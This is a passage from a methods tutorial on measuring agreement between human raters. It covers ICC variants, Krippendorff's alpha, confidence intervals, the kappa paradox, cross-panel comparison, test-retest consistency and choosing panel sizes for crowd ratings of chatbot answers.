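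An absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in severity between listeners, while a consistency ICC ignores them. In the earlier example, one listener gives three recordings 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is a perfect 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33. The variance between recordings is 1 and the variance between the listeners' severities is 2, so the recordings account for a third of the total.

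The formulas split the spread within items into a mean square for raters and a residual mean square:

consistency = (between − residual) / (between + (k − 1) × residual)

absolute agreement = (between − residual) / (between + (k − 1) × residual + (k/N) × (raters − residual))

In the worked dataset, the mean square is 0.889 for raters and 1.289 for the residual. Consistency is 0.43 and absolute agreement is 0.44, although consistency is normally the higher of the two. The order is reversed here because the raters' averages differ less than expected from residual noise alone, which makes the estimated variance in severity slightly negative, or zero in practice. This fits the earlier observation that all four raters have the same average once D is left out.

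The other distinction is between random and fixed raters. Raters are random if they are a sample from a larger pool and the conclusion should apply to the whole pool, and fixed if they are the only people who will ever do the rating. The calculation is often the same for both, but a result for fixed raters applies only to those raters, so a high ICC for four fixed experts is not evidence of how reliable a fifth would be.

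Software packages label intraclass correlations (ICCs) differently. This section's ICC(1) is often labeled ICC(1,1), two-way absolute agreement with random raters is often labeled ICC(2,1), and two-way consistency with fixed raters is often labeled ICC(3,1). The final 1 means that the coefficient measures the reliability of a single rating rather than a panel's average.

In most crowdsourced work, each item gets a different set of raters, and the one-way ICC suits that design. One answer may get three harsh raters and another three lenient ones, so differences in severity add error to comparisons between answers. The one-way ICC includes this error, while a consistency ICC excludes it and would overstate reliability. If each worker rates many items, the analyst can still estimate each worker's severity with a statistical model that allows for missing ratings.

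The one-way form is less suitable when the same people rate everything. For the two listeners it gives 0, while the absolute-agreement form gives 0.33. A harsh listener lowers the average of all three recordings equally, which leaves the spread between the averages unchanged but increases the spread of ratings within each recording. The one-way formula assumes that error adds to both spreads, so it subtracts too much. Interval alpha is also 0 for these two listeners. If every rater judges every item in the pilot but each item will have different raters later, the designer should use the absolute-agreement form to predict how reliable a single rating will be.

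### Finding the items behind a low coefficient

An alpha of 0.41 could mean that the raters disagree a little about every item or a lot about a few. Two checks distinguish these cases. The first is to compute each item's spread, measured here as the average squared difference between its ratings. The second is to recompute alpha with each item left out in turn.

| Answer | Average squared difference | Alpha without it | ICC(1) without it |
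|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| C | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| D | 10.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| E | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| F | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Both checks suggest that D is the main source of disagreement. Without D, the mean square within items falls from 1.222 to 0.4, alpha rises to 0.76, and ICC(1) rises to 0.79.

The two checks don't always match. The raters nearly agree on A and F, yet alpha falls to 0.27 when either is left out. These are the best and worst answers, so without one of them the rest are harder to tell apart. Leaving out C, on which all four raters agree exactly, barely changes alpha because C is in the middle and does little to separate the answers.

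A single item can noticeably change alpha even in a somewhat larger table. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, the four observers gave one item four different codes. When Hughes left that item out, alpha for unordered categories rose from 0.743 to 0.857.

The same check works for raters. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes a free package for the statistical language R that can recompute alpha without any given item or rater. In the worked dataset, alpha is 0.33 without rater 1, 0.43 without rater 2, 0.32 without rater 3 and 0.55 without rater 4. All four values are well below 0.76, so no single rater is responsible for the low figure.

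However, leaving out one rater at a time can't reveal a two-against-two split, because at least one person remains on each side. Grouping the four raters by how they scored D gives an alpha of 0.94 for raters 1 and 3 and 0.86 for raters 2 and 4. These figures are inflated because the pairs were chosen for agreeing about D, but they suggest two fairly consistent pairs with one serious difference between them.

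The designer should read answer D, ask the raters for their reasons if possible, and report alpha both with and without D. The designer should not delete D just because the raters disagree about it. Deleting such items makes the rest look more reliable, and the main study will presumably contain more answers like D.

### A confidence interval for the coefficient

Another six answers would have given a different alpha. The bootstrap estimates how different by treating the pilot's items as a stand-in for all the items that might have been chosen:

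1. Draw six answers at random from the six, allowing repeats, and keep each answer's four ratings together.
2. Compute alpha for the answers drawn.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% confidence interval.

Each answer's ratings stay together because shuffling them between answers would destroy the agreement that alpha measures. One possible draw is A, A, C, D, F and F, which has an alpha of 0.54. Another is B, C, D, D, E and F, with an alpha of 0.10.

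With only six answers, there are 46,656 possible draws, few enough to compute the interval exactly. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.82, so the pilot is compatible with raters who agree no more often than chance and with raters who agree well.

Most of this uncertainty comes from D, which accounts for 73% of the squared distances within answers. A third of the draws leave D out, and about a quarter include it at least twice. Alpha depends heavily on how common answers like D are, and six answers are too few to tell whether they make up a sixth of all answers or a fiftieth.

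Even this wide interval is probably too narrow. With so few items, a draw with repeats includes on average only four of the six answers, so the draws vary less than fresh samples would. In Hughes's 2022 simulations, 95% intervals made this way contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Some software instead keeps expected disagreement fixed at its original value. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) does this on the grounds that expected disagreement is generally more stable, and it resamples pairs of ratings instead of whole items. Hughes's 2021 paper found that the resulting intervals were far too narrow and recommended resampling whole items, but still kept expected disagreement fixed. The 2022 paper rejected that too, because it ignores half of the uncertainty in a ratio of two estimates. In the worked dataset,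 however, fixing expected disagreement widens the interval, to between −0.38 and 0.87, because draws that repeat D no longer raise expected disagreement along with observed disagreement.

Hughes recommends the jackknife instead, which estimates uncertainty from how much the coefficient changes when each item is left out in turn. In the 2022 simulations, jackknife intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even for small datasets. The simplest version of the jackknife, applied to the alphas in the table above, gives a standard error of 0.37, nearly as large as alpha itself. The R package now offers both approaches. In *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Hughes prefers the jackknife for smaller datasets and the customary approach for larger ones.

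Adding items narrows the interval, but slowly. In the example from Button and colleagues with a kappa of 0.38, the 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.62 even with 100 children. Resampling items also keeps the raters fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how agreement might have differed with four other raters.

### Choosing a coefficient

The same ratings can give very different reliability values depending on the coefficient. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2018) compares 20 coefficients on four datasets. In one artificial dataset, four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies from 1 to 6. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, interval alpha 0.10, a two-way consistency ICC 0.16 and the average correlation between raters 0.24. Finn's coefficient, which Gwet recommends when the items are too alike for an ICC, was 0.92.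 Under a common set of verbal labels, these values range from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement. A statement that "reliability was 0.8" therefore means little without the name and form of the coefficient.

Experts disagree about whether an ICC is appropriate for a five-point scale. Gwet reserves it for measurements such as weight, where the possible values are not fixed in advance, and recommends weighted, chance-corrected coefficients when raters choose from a set list of scores. Ten Hove and colleagues accept treating rating scales with at least five points as interval data. The choice makes little practical difference in the worked dataset, where a quadratically weighted version of Fleiss' kappa is 0.39, interval alpha is 0.41, and ICC(1) is 0.45.

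Interval alpha or ICC(1), reported with a confidence interval, is a sensible default for quality scores from a crowd. Ordinal alpha is safer if the steps on the scale are clearly unequal. The table lists the usual requirements of each coefficient. Two-rater values are for raters 1 and 2.

| Coefficient | Data | Raters | Missing ratings | Worked dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses items that both rated | 83% (good/not good) |
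| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | The same two throughout | Uses items that both rated | 0.67 (good/not good) |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scale | The same two throughout | Uses items that both rated | 0.23 (quadratic) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Two or more, who may differ by item | Needs equal numbers of ratings per item | 0.59 (good/not good) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance | Two or more, who may differ by item | Allowed | 0.41 (interval) |
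| ICC, one-way | Numerical scores | Two or more, different for each item | Allowed, with adjusted k | 0.45 |
| ICC, two-way, absolute agreement | Numerical scores | Two or more, the same for every item | Basic formula needs a full table | 0.44 |
| ICC, two-way, consistency | Numerical scores, if severity doesn't matter | Two or more, the same for every item | Basic formula needs a full table | 0.43 |

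## Deciding what a low coefficient means

The worked pilot gave an alpha of 0.41. That is moderate agreement on one common scale, but too low for the data to be used under another rule. The designer couldn't tell from either whether the raters were careless, the instructions were unclear or people had different tastes.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known labels for kappa: slight (up to 0.20), fair (to 0.40), moderate (to 0.60), substantial (to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by the likelihood of multiple sclerosis. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* objects that the scale doesn't account for the number of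 raters, items and categories in a study.

The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts and look for relationships between the coded variables. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations between coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below that level. Values from 0.667 to 0.8 allowed only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a fairly low standard.

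Reidsma and Carletta tested whether a kappa of 0.8 is a sensible cutoff for training data. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added coding errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, they could have little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. This inflated its test results, because the test labels contained the same bias. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8.

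In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) reject fixed cut-offs for subjective crowd data. Before crowdsourcing, two graduate students would typically apply detailed guidelines to a balanced set of texts. Crowd workers vary much more in culture and training, many of their questions are subjective, and the category of interest is often rare. Careful annotation can therefore still produce a coefficient below 0.6. Wong and colleagues blame the fixed cut-offs for a decline in reporting, with many dataset builders now publishing no reliability figure.

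### Values for similar tasks

A more useful comparison is with published results for similar questions.

| Task | Coefficient | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | Song and colleagues, 2025 |
| Realism of generated images, 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | *Skill-Aligned Annotation*, 2026 |
| Quality of Chinese paintings, pairs compared directly | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
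| Quality of Chinese paintings, pairs inferred from scores | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Hateful posts, raters' own views | Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 | Röttger and colleagues, 2021 |
| Hateful posts, detailed guidelines | Fleiss' kappa | 0.78 | Röttger and colleagues, 2021 |
| Five emotions in faces, three cities | Cohen's kappa, generalised | 0.05 to 0.75 | Wong and colleagues, 2021 |

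Agreement on chatbot preferences falls in the same range, with kappas of 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. An alpha of 0.41 is therefore unremarkable for a question about helpfulness, but it would be worrying if the raters had been applying a detailed rulebook.

These comparisons are rough, partly because the table mixes different coefficients. Salminen, Al-Merekhi and colleagues (2018) found in *Inter-rater agreement for social computing studies* that the number of categories affected agreement scores more than the number of raters or items did. A typical value also may not be a good one, because other projects may have had unclear instructions too.

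### Comparing two panels

Wong and colleagues propose having a second panel rate the same items, with one change, such as different raters or new guidelines, and using this repeat as the benchmark. They measure agreement between the panels with cross-kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but every pair of ratings has one rating from each panel.

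If raters disagree a lot within each panel, the two panels can't agree closely with each other either. Wong and colleagues adjust for this by dividing by the panels' internal reliabilities:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of panel X × reliability of panel Y)

The result approximates the correlation that the two panels' average scores would have without rating error. A result near 1 means that raters from different panels disagree no more than raters from the same panel.

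Suppose raters 1 and 3 in the worked dataset came from one city and raters 2 and 4 from another. The average squared difference between the cities is 3.5 for ratings of the same answer and 4.22 for all ratings, so cross-kappa is 1 − 3.5 / 4.22 = 0.17. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.94 within the first city and 0.84 within the second, which gives a normalised value of 0.19. Without answer D, the normalised value would be 0.88, so the cities differ mainly over D. In a real study, the designer would have to define the groups before seeing the ratings.

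Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same form to label the same videos, choosing from 30 emotions or "unsure".

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
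| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest recognised sadness in much the same faces. For awe, agreement was very low both between the two cities and within each. For contentment, raters in Mexico City agreed moderately with each other, as did those in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups did not agree at all. They may have read the faces or understood the word differently. A designer who had recruited in only one of those two cities would have seen a moderate kappa and missed the disagreement between them.

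Kappa also varied with the raters. For contemplation, it was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. A confidence interval from resampling items would not have revealed this variation.

Wong and colleagues suggest that, instead of repeating a whole study, designers have trusted raters, such as experts or the designers themselves, rate a random subset, with at least two ratings per item. If the crowd agrees much more than the trusted raters do, the workers may be colluding or the guidelines may oversimplify the task. If it agrees much less, the guidelines may be unclear, the workers may lack skill, or the crowd may just be more diverse.

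The normalised figure is sensitive to small errors when reliability is low. Wong and colleagues attribute the −0.03 for contentment to estimation error. An error of the same size in the cross-kappa for awe would change its normalised value by 0.25.

### When one answer is rare

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters mark 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

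| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 95 | 2 |
| Rater 1: unacceptable | 2 | 1 |

Two raters label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 96. Each calls 97% of the answers acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31. If they had agreed on 48 acceptable and 48 unacceptable answers, again with four disagreements, kappa would have been 0.92. Statisticians call low kappa despite high agreement the kappa paradox. Krippendorff's alpha behaves the same way.

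Gwet attributes the paradox to the way kappa estimates chance agreement, and proposed a coefficient called AC1 with a different estimate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula, in which K is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of ratings in category k:

chance agreement = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

With two categories, the chance agreement used in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5. In the example it is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96.

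*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* objects that AC1 and kappa are not comparable, so the Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1. Kappa's low value is also defensible. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that kappa, like an ICC, reflects how well raters distinguish between items, so the same amount of error matters more when the items are nearly all alike.

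Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a way to measure agreement on each category separately. It divides the number of items that both raters put in a category by the average of the two raters' totals for that category. For "acceptable" this is 95 / 97, or 98%. For "unacceptable" it is 1 / 3, or 33%. If the purpose of the ratings is to find bad answers, the kappa of 0.31 correctly indicates a problem and the AC1 of 0.96 is misleading. Reporting both percentages is clearer than choosing between the coefficients.

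Checco, Roitero and colleagues (2017), in *Let’s Agree to Disagree*, designed a coefficient for crowd ratings, called Φ (phi), that avoids the paradox. It measures how closely the ratings of each item cluster, without comparing them with the spread of the whole dataset. The method fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded scale, to the ratings of each item. Every item has its own mean, but all items share one precision p, which is higher when ratings cluster more tightly. Then

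Φ = 1 − 2^(1 − p/2)

Φ approaches 1 as the ratings converge. It is 0 when they are spread evenly over the scale and negative when they cluster at both ends.

Checco and colleagues recommend at least five raters per item and five points on the scale, because Φ is biased upwards with few raters. In one of their examples, two raters who answered at random scored 0.73. Φ can also miss a single divisive item, because the method uses one shared precision for all items and treats that item as an exception among those that raters agree on. Φ measures agreement, not reliability, so raters who gave every answer a 3 would score 1.

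### Asking the same people again

Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives an item the same rating on a later occasion. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found only 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. The paper proposes a matrix that combines test-retest agreement with agreement between raters.

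| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters consistent over time** | Differing opinions | Clear task, good ratings |
| **Raters inconsistent over time** | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor ratings | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

With numerical scores, correlations can divide the variance more finely. The correlation between different raters estimates the share that comes from the items. Raters' scores correlate more strongly with their own repeat scores, and the difference between the two correlations estimates the share due to taste. The rest is momentary error. For dominance in the earlier face study, this gives about 37% for the faces, 25% for taste and 38% for error. For gender, it gives 79%, 8% and 13%. These figures are approximate because the method assumes that raters use similar spreads of scores and don't remember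 their first answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues tried out their matrix on four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. For each task, they chose 50 items that had divided earlier annotators. Sixteen crowd workers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. On average, a worker's two labels for an item matched 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their answers. Less contentious items would probably produce higher figures, but the small gap between the two averages suggests that much of the disagreement between workers came from inconsistency rather than settled opinion.

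The experiment did not validate the matrix. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels were not significantly related to where the items fell in the matrix. But the researchers agreed poorly with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47), so the labels were a weak test. The matrix is a reasonable way to choose what to investigate next, but it can't establish why raters disagreed about any one item.

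Preferences between chatbot answers can be unstable too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 comparisons (68.0%).

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
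|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This is a very small sample. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78%, and with only ten people the true uncertainty is probably larger. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be chance, but the researchers cited it as a reason to test their models only on strong preferences. Slight preferences are plausibly less stable, but 29 comparisons are weak evidence for leaving them out.

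Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which raters became less consistent as the delay before a retest grew, one over a few days and the other over a month. Raters are more likely to repeat a rating from memory after a short delay and to have changed their minds after a long one. Designers should therefore report the delay with the result.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions and taste

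Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of problems:

- **Error:** the rater did not follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't settle the answer.
- **Impossibility:** the item doesn't contain enough information.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the rater's values or opinions.
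- **Identity:** the wrong kind of rater answered, such as a language model in a study of human preferences.

All five can lower agreement, but they need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated every low-agreement rating as an error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. That is unfair to the workers, and replacing them doesn't fix an unclear task.

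Careless ratings tend to come from particular raters. Recalculating the coefficient with each rater left out in turn can identify them, but it also picks out raters who are merely strict. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five and 0.75 without one of them, who called 60% of the recordings abnormal when the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. That obstetrician could be careless, have a lower threshold for calling a recording abnormal, or be the only one who is right. Attention checks and repeated items can help determine whether carelessness is the cause.

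Unclear instructions usually affect most of the raters, and the disagreements often concentrate on one kind of item. The best evidence of unclear instructions is what raters say the question meant. If they disagree about whom an answer should help, for example, the designer can correct the wording and rerun the pilot, which should raise agreement.

Differences of taste persist when the same people rate again, and they tend to recur on similar items. A rater who dislikes long answers, for example, will mark down most of them. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether their labels are related. The test needs at least three categories, because with two, each rater's label on a disputed item determines the other's. The categories must also be unordered, because on a quality scale, near misses such as 5 and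 4 or 1 and 2 create a correlation even without a consistent difference in taste.

Raters can also review their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators did this for several questions. At first they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and set aside differing answers that did not really conflict, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They judged most of the remaining disagreements to be subjective, and accepted that the other annotators' answers rested on a valid reading. These reviews are inexpensive, but people who see that they are outnumbered may call their own opinion an error, so the designer should keep the original ratings.

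### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and most need no new ratings.

1. **Check the confidence interval.** If it covers both poor and good agreement, as the worked pilot's does, add items before changing anything else.
2. **Count how often raters used each answer.** If one answer dominates, report agreement for each category separately. If the pilot happened to contain too few bad items, draw a larger random sample.
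3. **Recompute the coefficient without each rater.** If one person accounts for most of the disagreement, look at that person's attention checks and read some of their ratings. Retrain or remove someone who misunderstood the task or didn't read the items, but not someone who is only strict or unusual.
4. **Read the items with the widest spread, and ask raters for their reasons.** If they understood the question differently, rewrite it and run a new pilot. If an item lacks the information they need, add it or remove the item.
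5. **Have the same raters repeat some items after a week or two.** If they often contradict themselves, simplify the question or plan for more ratings per item. Shorter sessions may also help, since agreement can decline over a project.
6. **If raters are consistent but still disagree, return to the purpose of the labels.** For a common standard, write a rule for the disputed cases and test it on new items. For people's own opinions, keep the disagreement, report it, and recruit enough raters to measure it. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for subjectivity as well as ambiguity, but that remedy suits only a common standard.

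## Choosing the panel size

Averaging cancels part of the error in individual ratings, so a label that averages several ratings is more reliable than a single rating. To decide how many people should rate each item, the designer needs the k-rater reliability, which is the reliability of the average of k people's ratings.

### From one rating to a panel

If k people rate each item independently, the variance between items stays the same, but the error variance of the average falls to 1/k of its value for one rating. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of a single rating:

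reliability of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the worked dataset, ICC(1) was 0.45 (0.4486 before rounding). For four raters, the formula gives 4 × 0.4486 / (1 + 3 × 0.4486) = 0.765. If another four people from the same pool rated the answers, their average ratings should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.765.

Solving the formula for k gives the panel size needed for a target reliability R:

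k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For the worked dataset, a target of 0.8 gives 4.9, so the designer needs five raters. A target of 0.9 gives 11.1, so the designer needs twelve. The table shows the panel size for other values, rounded up.

| Reliability of one rating | Raters for 0.7 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
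| 0.45 (worked dataset) | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.79 (worked dataset without D) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Answer D alone raises the panel size needed to reach 0.9 from three to twelve. A pilot without an answer like D would have led the designer to recruit far too few people, so it is worth repeating the calculation with both ends of the ICC's confidence interval. If the lower end is zero or negative, as it was for alpha in the worked pilot, there may be no panel large enough, and the pilot needs more items.

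If each item will have different raters, a consistency ICC would make the panel too small, because it leaves out differences in severity.

A reliability target is easier to judge when converted into points on the rating scale. In the worked dataset, the error in one rating has a standard deviation of √1.222, or 1.11 points. The standard error is 0.55 points for an average of four ratings and 0.32 for an average of twelve. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. The difference between two averages of twelve has a standard error of 0.45, so even twelve raters could not reliably separate two answers half a point apart.

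### A test of the formula

Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula in *k-Rater Reliability* on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs rated for similarity. Thirteen people rated each pair in the original study, and later researchers used only the averages. Wong and Paritosh repeated the study twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, again with 13 ratings per pair. They drew k ratings per pair from each repeat, averaged them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages.

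Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of thirteen, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from 0.574. The prediction also stayed close to the measured values when Wong and Paritosh estimated r from only two ratings per pair. A pilot with many items and two raters each can therefore be enough to plan a much larger panel.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the panel's average (k-rater reliability), which describes the labels that people will use. If only k-rater reliability is reported, a high value could hide unclear instructions that the designer compensated for by hiring more raters.

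The formula applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a designer who plans to use them has to measure their reliability, for example by comparing the majority votes of two panels. Wong and Paritosh also leave open whether the usual cut-offs for agreement coefficients should apply to k-rater reliability.

In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) instead looked for the panel size at which the agreement coefficient settles. For each size, they drew 100 random panels, calculated the coefficient for each panel, and tested whether the standard deviation across panels was above 0.01. Six raters were enough for a task with 969 pairs of news videos and concepts. Four similar tasks with 59 to 234 pairs needed 11 to 14 raters, and word similarity needed about 12. Two tasks with 20 items each needed around 90 raters.

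One of those two tasks, sorting tweets about disasters, had alphas of 0.59 to 0.72, the highest of any task in the study. The large panel was therefore probably needed because alpha is unstable with so few items. This method shows how many raters it takes to measure agreement precisely, which can be very different from how many it takes to produce a reliable label.

### A reproducible average that nobody gave

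A large panel can produce a stable average that matches no one's opinion. Suppose half of all potential raters would give answer D a 1 and the other half would give it a 5. The average of a panel of four has a standard error of 1 point, so it could easily come out at 2 or 4. With 100 raters, the standard error is 0.2 points, and about 95% of panels would report an average between 2.6 and 3.4, although no rater would give D a 3.

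Answer C also averages 3, so adding raters makes the labels of C and D more alike. But a larger panel also shows more clearly that D's ratings form two groups and C's form one. The designer will see this difference only by keeping and examining the individual ratings.

### Sizing items and raters together

The Spearman-Brown formula treats the items being rated as fixed. When ratings are used to compare chatbots, the choice of prompts is another source of error, since a different set might have favoured a different chatbot. Generalizability theory extends the formula to several sources of error at once. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the theory to AI evaluation.

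Suppose several chatbots answer the same prompts, and the same raters score every answer. Four kinds of variance affect the comparison:

- **Chatbot:** real differences in average quality.
- **Chatbot by prompt:** a chatbot does unusually well or badly on particular prompts.
- **Chatbot by rater:** a rater especially likes or dislikes one chatbot's style.
- **Residual:** everything else, including momentary error.

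Rater severity and prompt difficulty drop out because they affect all the chatbots equally. With P prompts and k raters, the error variance and the generalizability coefficient G are

error = (chatbot by prompt) / P + (chatbot by rater) / k + residual / (P × k)

G = chatbot / (chatbot + error)

The designer estimates the four variances from a pilot, then tries different values of P and k. In an invented example, the variances are 0.10 for chatbot, 0.50 for chatbot by prompt, 0.02 for chatbot by rater and 1.00 for the residual, and the designer can collect up to 600 ratings per chatbot.

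| Prompts | Raters | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.0108 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.0098 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0120 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.0273 | 0.79 |

If one person gives all 600 ratings, their liking for a chatbot's style affects every rating and never averages out. Using only 20 prompts makes the results depend too much on which ones the designer picked. The best design is between these extremes, and any panel of three to ten raters does almost as well.

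If every prompt gets new raters, each of whom scores all the chatbots' answers to it, one rater per prompt becomes the best choice, with a G of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for 120 prompts with five raters each. The chatbot-by-rater variance is divided by 600 however the designer splits the budget, so only the chatbot-by-prompt term depends on the split. Most crowdsourced studies fall between these two cases, because each worker rates some but not all of the items.

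These comparisons assume that prompts cost nothing. If each prompt costs ten times as much as having one person rate its answers, the best panel size in the second case rises from one to between four and five.

### Spending a fixed number of ratings

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice between more items and more raters per item to two ways of judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals, for 1,000 ratings either way. The first plan gives a broad impression of the restaurant, while the second gives more information about each dish.

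To study this choice, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests that compare two AI models with human ratings. Model A is built to be better than model B, so a good test should detect the difference. The simulator works as follows:

1. For each item, draw the share of people who would give each answer, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". A distribution fitted to a real dataset supplies these shares.
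2. Draw k human ratings from the shares. Draw k outputs for model A from the same shares, so that A matches people as well as a model can.
3. Mix random noise into the shares and draw k outputs for model B. Noise makes up 30% of the mixture in the main results.
4. Score each model against the human ratings, and record the difference.
5. Run a second version in which every output of either model comes at random from A's shares or B's, so that neither model is better.
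6. Repeat both versions 1,000 times. The p-value measures how often the difference in the second version exceeds the difference in the first. A value of 0.05 or less means that the test can tell A from B.

Pandita and colleagues varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and k from 1 to 500. They fitted the simulator to four collections:

- **Toxicity:** 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated.
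- **DICES:** 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.
- **D3code:** 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- **Jobs:** 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each. Two of its questions served as separate datasets, one with five possible answers and the other with twelve.

The best panel size depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the shares of all the answers, so if people split 70 to 30, a model that splits 60 to 40 is closer to them than one that always gives the majority answer. The table shows the smallest budget needed to distinguish model A from model B, and the best panel size, k, at that budget.

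| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: best k | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When the metric was accuracy, rating more items usually worked better than collecting more ratings per item. Extra ratings make the majority answer more certain, but the simulator also draws more outputs from each model as k rises. Taking the most common output removes much of B's noise, which makes B harder to distinguish from A. The question with twelve answers was an exception, probably because a single rating often misses the most common answer when there are so many.

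More raters per item worked better when the metric was total variation, which depends on a good estimate of how people's ratings are split on each item. With only one rating, every item looks unanimous. If people are evenly split between two ratings, the estimated share has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten ratings and 5 with 100.

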